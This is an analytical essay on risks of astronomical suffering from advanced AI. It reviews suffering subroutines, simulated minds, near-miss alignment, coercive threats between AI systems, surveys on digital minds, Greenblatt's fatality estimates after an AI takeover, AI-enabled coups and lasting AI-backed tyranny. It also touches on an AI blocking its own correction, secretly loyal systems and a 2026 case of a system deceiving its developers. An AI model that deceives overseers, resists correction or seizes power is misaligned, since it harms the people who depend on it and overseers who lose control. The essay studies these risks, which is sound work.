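In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) begin with the idea that some fates are worse than death. In one study they cite, most hospital patients with severe illnesses said that being unable to get out of bed or relying on a feeding tube would be worse than death. Sotala and Gloor argue that a civilisation could also suffer a fate worse than its own end. They define an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering that vastly exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far, and they distinguish three kinds of outcome.

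| Outcome | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, part of the population suffers so much that the total overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history |
| Net suffering | At some time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than have mostly happy ones |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Over all of time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than have mostly happy ones |

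The woman has a strong objection to all three if she rejects offsetting. If she accepts it, she could tolerate astronomical suffering in a future that was happy enough overall. Thomas's rule adds up how good and bad people's lives are, so counting the happy and unhappy people isn't enough. Suppose a future contained a trillion people with welfare of 10 and 300 billion with welfare of −40. It would not be a net suffering outcome, because happy people would outnumber miserable ones by more than three to one, but its total welfare would be −2 trillion.

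The numbers could be far larger. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. They also point out that people with views like the woman's may be unmoved by the prospect of that many happy lives but still object strongly to that many suffering ones.

They think very capable AI could also prevent such lives. Competition between companies or states might lead to a world of digital workers who are most productive when anxious, even if hardly anyone wanted that result. People might also build games full of characters who can feel pain. A well-designed AI powerful enough to enforce rules everywhere could stop both. So a future without advanced AI, or with several weaker systems, might contain miserable lives that such an AI would have prevented.

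### Minds made for work or study

A misaligned AI could cause enormous suffering without wanting anyone to suffer. The simplest route, which Sotala and Gloor call suffering subroutines, has five steps:

1. An AI gains control of vast resources and gives no weight to suffering.
2. It builds huge numbers of simpler programs or robots to carry out its plans.
3. It guides them with something like pain, because that is an efficient way to make them avoid damage and mistakes.
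4. These states are felt, as pain is in animals.
5. Nobody is in a position to stop it.

Evolution gives the third step some support. Pain is widespread among animals and seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, which suggests it may be the simplest way to guide behaviour. Humans also evolved to feel empathy, but an AI with no equals would not need to get on with anyone, so it might lack empathy.

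The workers might not even have good experiences to make up for the bad ones. Sotala and Gloor draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while positive emotions encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships over time. An AI that wanted obedient workers might have a use for fear but see no point in joy. On Pummer's theory, the happiness in a life can cancel the reason its suffering gives us not to create it, but these lives would contain almost no happiness.

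Simulations are a second way to create miserable minds by accident. An AI might simulate people to study human psychology, or rerun the evolution of life to estimate what other civilisations are like. If the simulations were detailed enough to be conscious, the simulated people and animals would really suffer, and the AI might delete them once it had its answer. DiGiovanni adds that an AI might choose not to relieve their suffering because doing so would make the simulation less accurate. He compares the treatment of digital workers to slavery, in which owners often allowed suffering out of indifference.

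The main doubt is whether suffering would be useful to an AI. Evolution had to work with nerves and brains, but a designer may be able to get the same behaviour from a signal that nobody feels. The philosopher David Pearce has suggested that minds could be motivated entirely by different degrees of pleasure. Sotala and Gloor accept that suffering subroutines may be less common if suffering requires something special, such as a particular kind of self-model. DiGiovanni thinks this kind of s-risk is unlikely by default if it is very easy to design minds that don't suffer. But a completely indifferent AI would not make even a small effort to spare them suffering, so the outcome would depend on whether its most efficient design happened to involve it.

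Carl Shulman argues that if a few powerful agents deliberately created happiness as efficiently as possible, that happiness could exceed all the suffering that others caused by accident, so even a slight tendency towards kindness might make the future happy on balance. His argument assumes that intense happiness takes no more resources to produce than intense suffering, and it fails if a single indifferent AI controls everything. It is somewhat reassuring, but only to people who think that one digital mind's happiness can make up for another's misery.

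An AI that cared about happiness could do this too. Sotala and Gloor imagine an AI with roughly the goals of a classical utilitarian. It accepts an estimate that each second of delay in settling space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives. If robots that suffer were the quickest to develop, the AI might build them rather than wait for better ones. The woman would not count the delay as a loss, but she would object strongly to creating the robots.

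### A goal that is almost right

The suffering in the previous cases is a side effect. An AI could also create miserable lives because its developers had almost succeeded in teaching it what people value. Suppose it learned that there should be many people but had a mistaken idea of what makes their lives good. It would keep existing people alive and create new ones, perhaps in enormous numbers, in conditions they hated. If it were powerful enough to prevent anyone from correcting it, the mistake could become permanent.

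Sotala and Gloor illustrate how values can go wrong with an example from Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from history might give too much weight to a similar belief. Its instructions could also be too permissive. If its creators told it to give every living person a galaxy and not to interfere, some of those people would almost certainly use their galaxies for cruelty.

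A single, much smaller error might make an AI that has a detailed description of what humans value pursue the opposite. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless case at OpenAI, where researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

The main reason to doubt that this route would lead to mass suffering is that developers would have to solve most of a very hard problem, fail at a crucial part of it, and miss the failure until it was too late to correct. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI whose training went badly wrong would probably be indifferent to it. Partial progress on alignment could therefore make this particular danger worse, and DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be reliably good for reducing s-risks.

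Some researchers have proposed designs that would make such an error less harmful. One is never to give an AI a complete description of human values, so that it lacks the information to work out what people would find worse than death. Another is a simple fallback goal that takes over if the main goal fails certain safety checks. An AI that ended up with a modest and harmless goal might still be a disaster for people now alive, but it would have no reason to create miserable people.

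The people an AI kept alive in terrible conditions would include some who are alive today. They are necessary people, so even someone who counts only the living would object on their behalf. Someone who accepts the asymmetry would also object on behalf of these people's descendants and any new minds the AI created, who would soon outnumber them.

### Conflict and threats

Disputes between powerful AI systems with different goals could create miserable lives. If one system aimed to prevent suffering, another could try to win concessions by threatening to cause suffering. It might carry out the threat if the two failed to agree, even though neither system had suffering as an end goal.

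This would require several systems of comparable power, at least one of which cared about suffering, and a breakdown in bargaining between them. Both sides would lose if it happened, so they would have good reason to reach an agreement first, and very capable systems might be better than humans at doing so. DiGiovanni replies that human states also lose by going to war, and that the reasons rational people fail to avoid wars could apply to AI systems too. He adds that training might favour a readiness to retaliate, much as evolution did in humans. We can only guess how often such disputes would happen and whether they would involve suffering on a large scale.

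A single dominant AI would have no rivals on Earth, which would largely remove this danger. But if it were indifferent to suffering, nobody could stop it from building the suffering workers described earlier. The woman therefore can't say in general whether to prefer one powerful AI or many.

### Digital minds and how many there might be

Most of these routes involve digital minds, which are computer systems that have experiences. They matter to the number of miserable lives because people could copy a program far faster than they can raise a child. They might also run very quickly, and *Digital Minds* discusses the possibility that one could have many lifetimes of experience within a few hours. Even if only a small proportion of such a population were miserable, those minds could outnumber all the humans who have ever lived. But if no computer can suffer, none of these programs would have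 a miserable life.

To find out what informed people expect, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 participants in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). These included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers and other academics. The survey asked only about minds that could benefit or be harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human, so it left out simpler minds, which might include many of the suffering subroutines.

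The median participant thought it 90% likely that digital minds are possible in principle and 73% likely that somebody will create one. The median estimate of the chance that this happens was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. The estimates for 2040 varied considerably between groups, with a median of about 50% among researchers on digital minds and among AI specialists, 35% among philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the forecasters, of whom there were only seven.

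Caviola and Saad then told participants to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They asked how long it would take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as various numbers of humans.

| Equivalent number of humans | Median answer | Mean answer, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33.2 years |
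| 1 billion | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are much higher because a few participants expected growth to take centuries or longer. Those who expected rapid growth pointed out that whoever could train one digital mind would probably have enough computers to run many copies. By one calculation, a trillion digital minds would need 10<sup>27</sup> operations a second, which might be available by the time the first one exists. This assumes that each mind needs about as much computation as a human brain, or 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Others thought that energy, cost, regulation or lack of demand would limit the numbers.

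Participants also judged whether the welfare of all digital minds combined would be positive or negative ten years after the first one. On a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), the median was 5 and the mean 4.4. About 20% of those who answered expected it to be negative. Optimists thought developers might design digital minds to enjoy their work, or the minds might be able to change themselves. Pessimists mentioned painful training, dull tasks and owners who did not believe their systems could feel anything.

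That 20% is a share of participants, not the probability of a miserable future. The question also covered every way people might create digital minds, whether or not AI was misaligned. A positive balance would not be enough for the woman if she rejected offsetting, because even if only 1% of a trillion digital minds were miserable, that would be ten billion miserable minds.

It is unclear how to count digital minds. Caviola and Saad considered telling participants what makes something one digital mind rather than several, but struggled to find a suitable criterion. Suppose a program runs a million times and is miserable in one run out of every thousand and happy in the rest. If all the runs belong to one life, that life may be very good overall, but if each run is a separate life, a thousand lives are miserable. A theory that lets happiness make up for suffering more easily within a life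 than between lives could permit running the program if the runs form one life and forbid it if they are separate lives.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They recommend comparing it with a larger survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public about AI with subjective experience. The researchers' median estimate of the chance that such AI would exist was 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's median estimates were 30% and 60%, so these broader groups were no more sceptical than Caviola and Saad's sample.

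Respondents to a 2026 survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, which was mainly about consciousness in infants, were more cautious. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), when asked which groups contain some conscious members, 14 of them (6%) selected current AI systems and 97 (39%) selected future ones. They could not answer that they were unsure, so the other 61% may include many who did not know. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) describes a similar division among researchers. A team that compared AI systems with leading theories of consciousness found no strong candidate among those it examined but thought future systems might qualify. A minority argue that, on one of those theories, some existing systems may already be conscious.

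None of these surveys covered how likely a misaligned AI would be to create digital minds. A conscious mind also wouldn't necessarily be miserable, since its experiences might never be unpleasant. But a misaligned AI might create kinds of minds that human developers would avoid creating for ethical or legal reasons.

### Would a takeover kill everyone?

Humans can suffer, so what happens to us under a misaligned AI matters even if digital minds are impossible. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from the collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human control, and argue that none of these requires a conscious or hostile AI. If humans lost control but survived, many generations could follow, and the quality of their lives would depend on what the AI allowed.

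Ryan Greenblatt estimates the chances in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He supposes that misaligned AI systems have seized effectively all power, and guesses that about half of the people then alive would die on average and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He arrives at the second figure by adding three separate dangers:

| Cause of extinction | Chance, given a takeover |
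|---|---|
| Rapid industrial growth that makes Earth uninhabitable | 15% |
| An AI that actively wants to kill people, or to change them so much that it amounts to killing them | 4% |
| Killing during the takeover or to secure control | 5% |

In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which accounts for roughly another quarter of humanity.

Industrial growth would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to keep us alive. But Greenblatt thinks that protecting humans would probably slow the growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use, so even a very slight motive to protect us might be enough. He thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have such a motive, either because it cared a little itself or because it expected to deal with others who did. He puts the chance that a slight motive would fail at 20%,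 for instance because the AI was impatient or because several AI systems were racing one another. Together, these guesses give about a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and is enough. The possibility of a stronger motive improves the odds a little.

A commenter on the notes agreed with much of the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10 to 15%. The commenter argued that if training failed badly enough to permit a takeover, it would be unlikely to leave any real concern for humans intact. A slight preference might also have little effect on a long series of decisions, because the AI would have many opportunities to abandon it.

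According to another reply, an AI would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. Humans would resist once they saw that the AI was destroying the conditions they needed to live, and the AI would then either lose or decide to remove the threat. The reply's estimate of the expected share of people killed after a takeover is about 89%. A reader commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an older post that predicts everyone will die, put the chance of a takeover involving billions of deaths nearer to 50% than 99%.

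All of these figures are personal judgements, and Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort. He doesn't think the exact number should make much difference to what most people do, because a takeover would ruin the long-term future whether or not humans survived it. The number should matter more to the woman, because the deaths of people now alive are a large part of her objection to a takeover, and she would consider eight billion deaths much worse than four billion.

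Greenblatt mentions that living people might suffer fates at least as bad as death, but he gives no probability for this. He also excludes anyone the AI might simulate later. The woman would have little to object to on behalf of later generations if the AI kept a small human population in comfort, but she might consider survival worse than extinction if it kept those people in misery.

His point about slight concern could apply to digital workers too. If an AI could spare them from suffering while giving up almost nothing, a slight concern for them might be enough. But an AI might have learned to care a little about humans without caring at all about the programs it uses.

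### Where the probabilities come from

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the probability of extinction caused by AI at roughly 3% this century. Estimates of s-risks are much vaguer. Sotala and Gloor argue that s-risks are about as probable as extinction, but they don't give a figure for either. They base this on several plausible routes to s-risks, which they compare with past events, such as factory farming and the slave trade, in which new technology greatly increased suffering.

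To DiGiovanni, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. This may be compatible with the earlier position, whose definition includes futures where only a small part of a vast population suffers. There is no direct evidence of s-risks, and DiGiovanni's judgement also rests on general considerations. Most intelligent beings want things other than suffering, but technology gives them more power to cause suffering as they pursue those things.

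The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* accepts that nobody can calculate the precise probability of an s-risk, but argues that it is too high to ignore because an s-risk could happen in many independent ways. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a nearly 10% chance of at least one. But the routes that involve misaligned AI are not independent, because most of them require computers that can suffer. A single discovery about consciousness could therefore rule out several at once. The essay's examples also include animal farming and oppressive governments, which don't require digital minds, but these have little bearing on misaligned AI.

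The expert survey reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* can't fill the gap. Participants rated the risk to the welfare of AI systems, but the harm scale did not include harm to such systems, so the organisers asked participants to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and some explained that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The organisers left this risk out of the main chart.

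The woman can at least estimate the probability by multiplying three others: the chance that a misaligned AI takes control, the chance that it then creates or keeps alive vast numbers of beings that can suffer, and the chance that their lives are miserable. If she put each at 10%, the result would be 0.1%, or one in 1,000. If she put each at 30%, it would be 2.7%, which is 27 times as high. Even the lower figure is above the threshold of about one in 4,000 from the earlier example of a very large miserable future.

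The behaviour of AI systems so far can provide much support for only the first of these three probabilities. When a system deceived its developers or ignored their instructions in 2026, that was evidence about how hard it is to give AI the right goals, but not that a misaligned AI would create minds that suffer.

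## Lasting authoritarian rule backed by AI, 2008 to 2026

An AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could also make human lives miserable if the owner were a tyrant. The woman in the example is concerned with how long such a tyranny could last and how many of the people born under it would have miserable lives.

### How earlier tyrannies ended

The economist Bryan Caplan discusses how long authoritarian and totalitarian governments last in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). An authoritarian government concentrates power in one leader or party but leaves people some private life. A totalitarian government also tries to remake what people believe, and controls nearly everything they do. Caplan notes that authoritarian governments have often lasted a long time, whereas the main totalitarian ones did not, and he asks whether the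 totalitarian ones were bound to fail or whether their victims were simply lucky.

He thinks it was largely luck. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, and Hitler could have avoided it with a less aggressive foreign policy. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while they starved millions to death. The Soviet Union and China changed when new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the Soviet slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping let Chinese people return to fairly normal lives, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms ended in the collapse of the Soviet state. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives similar causes: war, resistance and failed succession plans.

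Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make such regimes last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet state could keep the population afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat came from secret sceptics inside the party, who could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could shut out the rest of the world, but it would stop learning from other countries and might eventually become too weak to resist them. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because there would be no freer country to envy or fear.

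He put the chance that such a world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for 1,000 years or more at 5%. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He admits that these are guesses, but they show how much he thinks the risk depends on political unification. He also warned that exaggerated fears of some other catastrophe could become the excuse for unification. The same worry comes up in the debate over how to enforce a pause in AI development.

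### What AI would change

Caplan's chapter discusses AI in a footnote. Bostrom had suggested in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) that the first country or group of countries to make a breakthrough in a technology like AI or nanotechnology might use it to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that one country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to do so.

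That reply is less reassuring about a seizure of power within one country, which might need only a short lead. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, anyone who wanted to seize or hold power needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders and the population to keep working. Any of them could refuse, and soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on crowds. If AI systems could do these jobs, a small group could manage without most of the people who might have stopped it.

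Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally, even when his orders are illegal. The developers of an AI system could make it secretly loyal to themselves, which might go unnoticed until the armed forces depended on the system. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. All three seem easier to prevent before the systems are in place. For instance, outside experts could check them for hidden loyalties, and several institutions could share control of the most powerful ones.

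AI could also help a regime deal with sceptics inside the party, a weakness that Caplan thought surveillance would miss. He imagined that a future regime might use brain scans or genetic tests to keep them out. An AI system that could follow every official's conversations might find many of them without either method, and a regime whose officials were mostly machines would have fewer human sceptics.

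Caplan's other technological worry was that rulers might stop dying. He thought Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, a regime could last even without an immortal ruler. It could keep a very detailed digital record of the ruler's values, store many copies, and compare them to detect errors or tampering. AI systems could then enforce those values and return to the record whenever their own aims began to drift. The three writers argue that such an institution could survive for millions of years if no outside power could destroy it.

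This would work only if the ruler's AI systems reliably obeyed orders. A dictator who trusted badly aligned systems with the army might lose power to them in the kind of takeover described in the previous section. Members of the ruling group might also quarrel before agreeing on whose values to preserve.

### Lock-in or extinction

In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held on 17 March 2025, Mogensen and MacAskill disagreed about the chance of lock-in. Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas improvements to a society's values or institutions may well fade unless something locks them in. He asked MacAskill whether the case for attempting such improvements depended on lock-in happening fairly soon.

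MacAskill answered that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely than extinction this century". He thought it could happen through rule enforced by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work people can do, possibly under rulers whom the AGI had made immortal. It could also happen because whoever settled a star system might be able to defend it against any attacker. Mogensen said his gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, but that a lot depended on what lock-in meant and he hadn't thought about it much.

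The definition of "extinction" also mattered. The organisers had defined it as the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include AI. If an AI killed every human and then spread through space, their definition might not count this as extinction, though the woman would count eight billion deaths.

MacAskill gave new figures in May 2026, in a comment under a post by Hutchinson (2026), *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* He gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 will stop Earth's life from ever spreading to the stars. He gave a more than 50% chance that an event by then will meaningfully affect the long-term value of civilisation, or somewhat less if the effect has to be predictable. The second figure includes changes for the better, and changes for the worse that would leave nobody miserable, so it is not an estimate of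 lasting tyranny.

Hutchinson is less sure that anything other than extinction can be locked in, because the effects of people's actions tend to fade within centuries and often within years. She accepts that AGI might remove one common way for dictatorships to end, the death of the dictator. But new technology has also upset the balance of power many times, and advanced AI would bring a lot of new technology very quickly. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, responds to the argument about fading effects by saying that this century might fix values, institutions and the distribution of resources indefinitely. Nobody has yet observed a society run by AGI, so the history that supports Hutchinson's doubt may be a poor guide, but the other side has no better evidence.

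The disagreement matters more to the woman than to someone who counts only people now alive. Michael St Jules, a researcher who took part in the 2025 discussion, holds views close to hers. He reasoned that preventing extinction would save billions of people, but that if we survive, astronomically more beings could come after us. He therefore gives priority to making their lives go well. The woman's concern for future beings is about misery, so his argument gives her a reason to worry about lock-in only if many of the lives under it would be miserable.

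### When an oppressed life is a miserable one

Most people in history have lived under rulers they did not choose. If oppression were enough to make a life worse than no life, nearly all of them would have had miserable lives, and few of us believe that about our ancestors. A woman who cannot vote, travel or say what she thinks may still love her children and enjoy her work. She has been wronged, but her life need not be miserable in the sense that matters to the asymmetry.

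Surveys of life satisfaction support this distinction. Respondents rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. In the World Happiness Report for 2022, which averages three years of answers, Saudi Arabia scored about 6.5, China about 5.6 and democratic Japan about 6.0. Afghanistan came last with about 2.4, though most of that period fell before the Taliban retook power. Caplan likewise remarks that many authoritarian regimes provide their citizens with reasonable prosperity and happiness.

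The figures cannot isolate these governments' effects on people's lives, because oil wealth raises some scores and war and poverty lower others. The interviewers also don't visit prisons, and some people may be afraid to answer honestly. North Korea does not appear in the ranking. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes the lives of most of its 26 million people as filled with misery. Nearly half the population is malnourished, and the state uses forced labour and torture in its political prison camps. The essay also attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, but death tolls are a poor measure of misery too. North Korea has killed far fewer people in recent decades than Stalin or Mao did, despite the misery there, and someone whom a regime murders at sixty may have had a good life until then.

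Another reason not to rely on today's scores is that rulers' incentives could change. Present-day rulers need people to work, pay taxes and fight, so they have some reason to keep most of them fed and fairly content. A ruler whose machines did all this would lose that reason, but he might also have less reason to terrorise anyone. According to Caplan, totalitarian governments needed only a small part of their brutality to stay in power and used most of it to remake people's behaviour. He adds that drugs or genetic engineering might one day make people want to do what the government asks, so it could do without extreme violence. The lives of people who could neither help nor threaten their rulers would therefore depend heavily on what those rulers wanted.

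Even if everyone answered honestly, we would still have to decide below which score a life is worse than no life. Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) collects several attempts to estimate that score. The last column of the table applies each estimate to an imaginary country where scores follow a bell curve with an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 2.

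| What researchers asked about | Sample | Average answer | Share of the imaginary country below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The point at which life is worse than dying | 70 people in Ghana and Kenya | 0.56 | 0.7% |
| The point at which life is no longer worth living | 79 people in the UK | 1.26 | 1.7% |
| How people trade length of life against its quality | 75 people in the UK | 2.00 | 4.0% |
| The level at which they would prefer to be alive rather than dead | 35 people | 2.49 | 6.6% |
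| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 128 people in the UK | 5.30 | 46% |

The last row measures something different, since someone can be dissatisfied with life and still very glad to have it. Without that row, the share of people with miserable lives still varies almost tenfold, from 0.7% to 6.6%. The smallest figures are especially rough, because the bell curve would put 0.3% of people below zero, which is impossible. *Global life satisfaction distribution*, which estimates the share of people with negative lives in a similar way, warns that the neutral point is very uncertain and varies between countries and even between individuals.

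The samples are tiny, but larger ones would not remove the main difficulty. The questions in the first four rows compare being alive with being dead, whereas the asymmetry concerns whether a life as a whole is worse than never having lived. A prisoner might go on living for his daughter's sake and still wish he had never been born, while a dying woman might want her life to end soon and be grateful for the eighty years before it. An estimate of the neutral point based on answers about staying alive could therefore be too high or too low.

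Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* reports the pilot study behind two of the table's rows. In a comment on a forum copy of the paper, a reader whose chronic illness causes constant suffering objected to the assumption that the worst imaginable wellbeing is worse than not existing. The reader would prefer most of their worst days after therapy to most of their best days before it, but could not have known before therapy how much better life could be. If this is common, people born into a closed society might give their lives middling scores because they had never seen anything better.

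### A regime with ten billion subjects

Suppose a world government rules ten billion people, the population stays constant, and everyone lives for 80 years. Then 125 million people are born each year. The table counts only people born after the regime begins, because even someone who counts only the living would object on behalf of those alive at the start. It assumes that a miserable life contains 40 years of suffering, and that every other life contains five years of suffering and enough happiness to be good overall.

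| Share with miserable lives | Miserable lives in 100 years | Miserable lives in 10,000 years | Years of suffering in miserable lives, first 100 years | Years of suffering in tolerable lives, first 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 125 million | 12.5 billion | 5 billion | 62 billion |
| 10% | 1.25 billion | 125 billion | 50 billion | 56 billion |
| All | 12.5 billion | 1.25 trillion | 500 billion | None |

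The number of miserable lives depends as much on how long the regime lasts as on how cruel it is. If 1% of its subjects are miserable for 10,000 years, there are as many miserable lives as if all of them are miserable for a century. Estimates of the total can therefore vary more with whether the regime is assumed to survive its founder than with which plausible neutral point is used.

The last column matters only on views that count suffering inside lives that are good overall. If 1% of people are miserable, such a view counts more than thirteen times as much suffering as one that counts only the suffering in miserable lives. Benatar would count all of it. On Pummer's theory, the happiness in a tolerable life can stop its suffering from counting when the alternative is that nobody is born. But the suffering has no such excuse if a free society could have given people just as much happiness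 without those five years.

Whether happy lives can offset miserable ones matters here too. If each miserable life is worth −40, each tolerable one is worth +5, and 10% of the later people are miserable, the average is +0.5. Under Thomas's wide, hard rule, this future is then not objectionable compared with one in which nobody is born after the present generation. It becomes objectionable when more than one in nine of the later people are miserable. Under a rule without offsetting, every regime in the table is objectionable.

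The regime comes out much worse when compared with a free society of the same size. Suppose everyone in the free society would be at +10. Under Thomas's rule, the whole difference then counts, even if the two societies contain different people. With 1% miserable, about nine-tenths of the loss falls on subjects whose lives are merely less good than free lives. On a narrow view, that part doesn't count unless the same people would exist in both societies. So the woman can object to lasting oppression as such if she accepts a wide view, but on a narrow view her objection on behalf of later generations depends mainly on the few who are miserable.

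### Rulers who want people to suffer

The share of miserable lives could be much higher if the people in charge wanted others to suffer. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) describes leaders with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic, manipulative or sadistic traits. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered their loved ones to watch. After the failed attempt on his life in 1944, Hitler had the plotters hanged with piano wire and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film of their deaths repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann think such people may be more common among political, military and business leaders than in the general population, because people with these traits often crave power and the traits may help them get it.

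They argue that advanced AI would make these leaders more dangerous. A reckless ruler might ignore signs that a new system was unsafe, and a ruthless one would be more willing to make threats and carry them out. The worst possibility is a sadist who has obedient AI and never dies of old age, since nobody would be left to restrain him.

The historical evidence that a leader's personality causes mass suffering is suggestive at best. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence that malevolent rulers increase wider dangers, such as war and extremism, "fairly weak". Historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or an extreme ideology might explain the same atrocities. But these doubts matter less for an AI-backed dictator, who would no longer need most of the kinds of people who shared responsibility for past atrocities.

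A ruler need not be a sadist to want people to suffer. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people that asked about punishment. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, between 11% and 14% gave all three of these answers:

- if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever;
- evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever;
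- at least 1% of humanity deserves this.

In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 19% and 25% did. One per cent of the people now alive is about 80 million. The survey suggests that a wish for evil people to suffer endlessly is not limited to a few disturbed people. It does not show that many of these respondents would carry out the punishment if they could, since they did not have to act on their answers. But a ruler with strong AI might be able to satisfy such a wish, and making AI obey its owner would increase this danger.

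Most power-seekers probably don't seek power in order to make people suffer. In a comment under *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one participant argues that someone who merely wants to conquer has no built-in motive to inflict extreme suffering, and might be open to compromise or changing their mind. Tyler John, another participant in the 2025 symposium, expects suffering, whether accidental or intentional, to account for a very small part of how our descendants use their energy. But he found the worst extremes more troubling than the best were attractive. The woman has even more reason to be troubled, because a small part of a vast future could contain a great many miserable lives.

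Counting lives could also understate how bad deliberate cruelty would be. If a regime could keep a prisoner alive and in pain for 10,000 years, the prisoner would count as one miserable life but would suffer for as long as 250 of the miserable people in the table combined.

If digital minds can suffer, a human ruler could make far more of them suffer than he could humans. He could have an enemy copied and punish each copy, or fill a simulated hell with minds that had done nothing wrong. This would not involve misaligned AI, because the systems running the simulation would be following their instructions.

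A ruler might cause more misery through neglect than through punishment, because he would have practical uses for digital workers and no need to hate them. In a free society, researchers could investigate whether such workers suffered, and campaigners could demand better treatment. A dictator could forbid both, especially if the workers ran his police and army. He might be able to end their suffering easily by ordering a different design, but he would first have to believe that they could suffer and care enough to give the order.

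## Would slowing AI mean fewer miserable lives? The debate of 2023 to 2026

The prospect of suffering digital workers or a permanent tyranny gives the woman a reason to slow AI only if a delay would lower the expected number of miserable lives or make those lives less bad. Delaying a dangerous technology doesn't always make it less dangerous, and even people who share her concern about misery disagree about whether slowing AI would help.

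The answer depends partly on the kind of delay. A short pause mainly affects how well prepared people are when the technology arrives. A lasting ban on superintelligence (AI that far surpasses human abilities) could rule out some futures, including many with digital minds.

### What people could do with the time

Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024) describes the usual argument for a pause, which is that work on AI safety and governance is far behind where it needs to be and a pause would let it catch up. In one online debate, a supporter of delay guessed that a well-timed pause of five years or less could halve the risk of an existential catastrophe, because researchers would get much more safety work done. That guess is not an estimate of how much misery a pause would prevent, since such a catastrophe may or may not leave anyone alive to suffer.

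Digital minds provide a more direct argument. In *Pausing AI is the only safe approach to digital sentience*, Holly Elmore draws on earlier research on wild animal welfare. We can make reasonable guesses about what other animals feel because their brains and ours have a common origin, but language models have no such connection to us. A model might enjoy giving the right answer, or it might give it under the threat of terrible pain. If its feelings have nothing to do with its words, asking it how it feels would be useless. Elmore concludes that people should stop creating such minds until they understand them better.

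Elmore runs the campaign group PauseAI US and accepts the procreation asymmetry, so this is close to the argument the woman needs. The possible scale makes the argument more urgent. *Digital Minds* quotes a warning by Saad and Bradley that digital suffering could quickly exceed all the suffering in the history of life on Earth. If businesses everywhere came to depend on AI systems that turned out to have bad lives, it would be hard to give those systems up, as it is now with factory farming.

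One reader replied that a pause on more advanced AI would not stop people from running the systems they already had. If weaker systems can suffer, people might run many more copies of them to do the work of one larger system. Animal campaigners face a similar problem when someone switches from beef to chicken, because it takes many chickens to replace one cow. Elmore agreed that a pause could have this effect in principle, but thought the benefits of extra time and of creating fewer untested minds were much greater.

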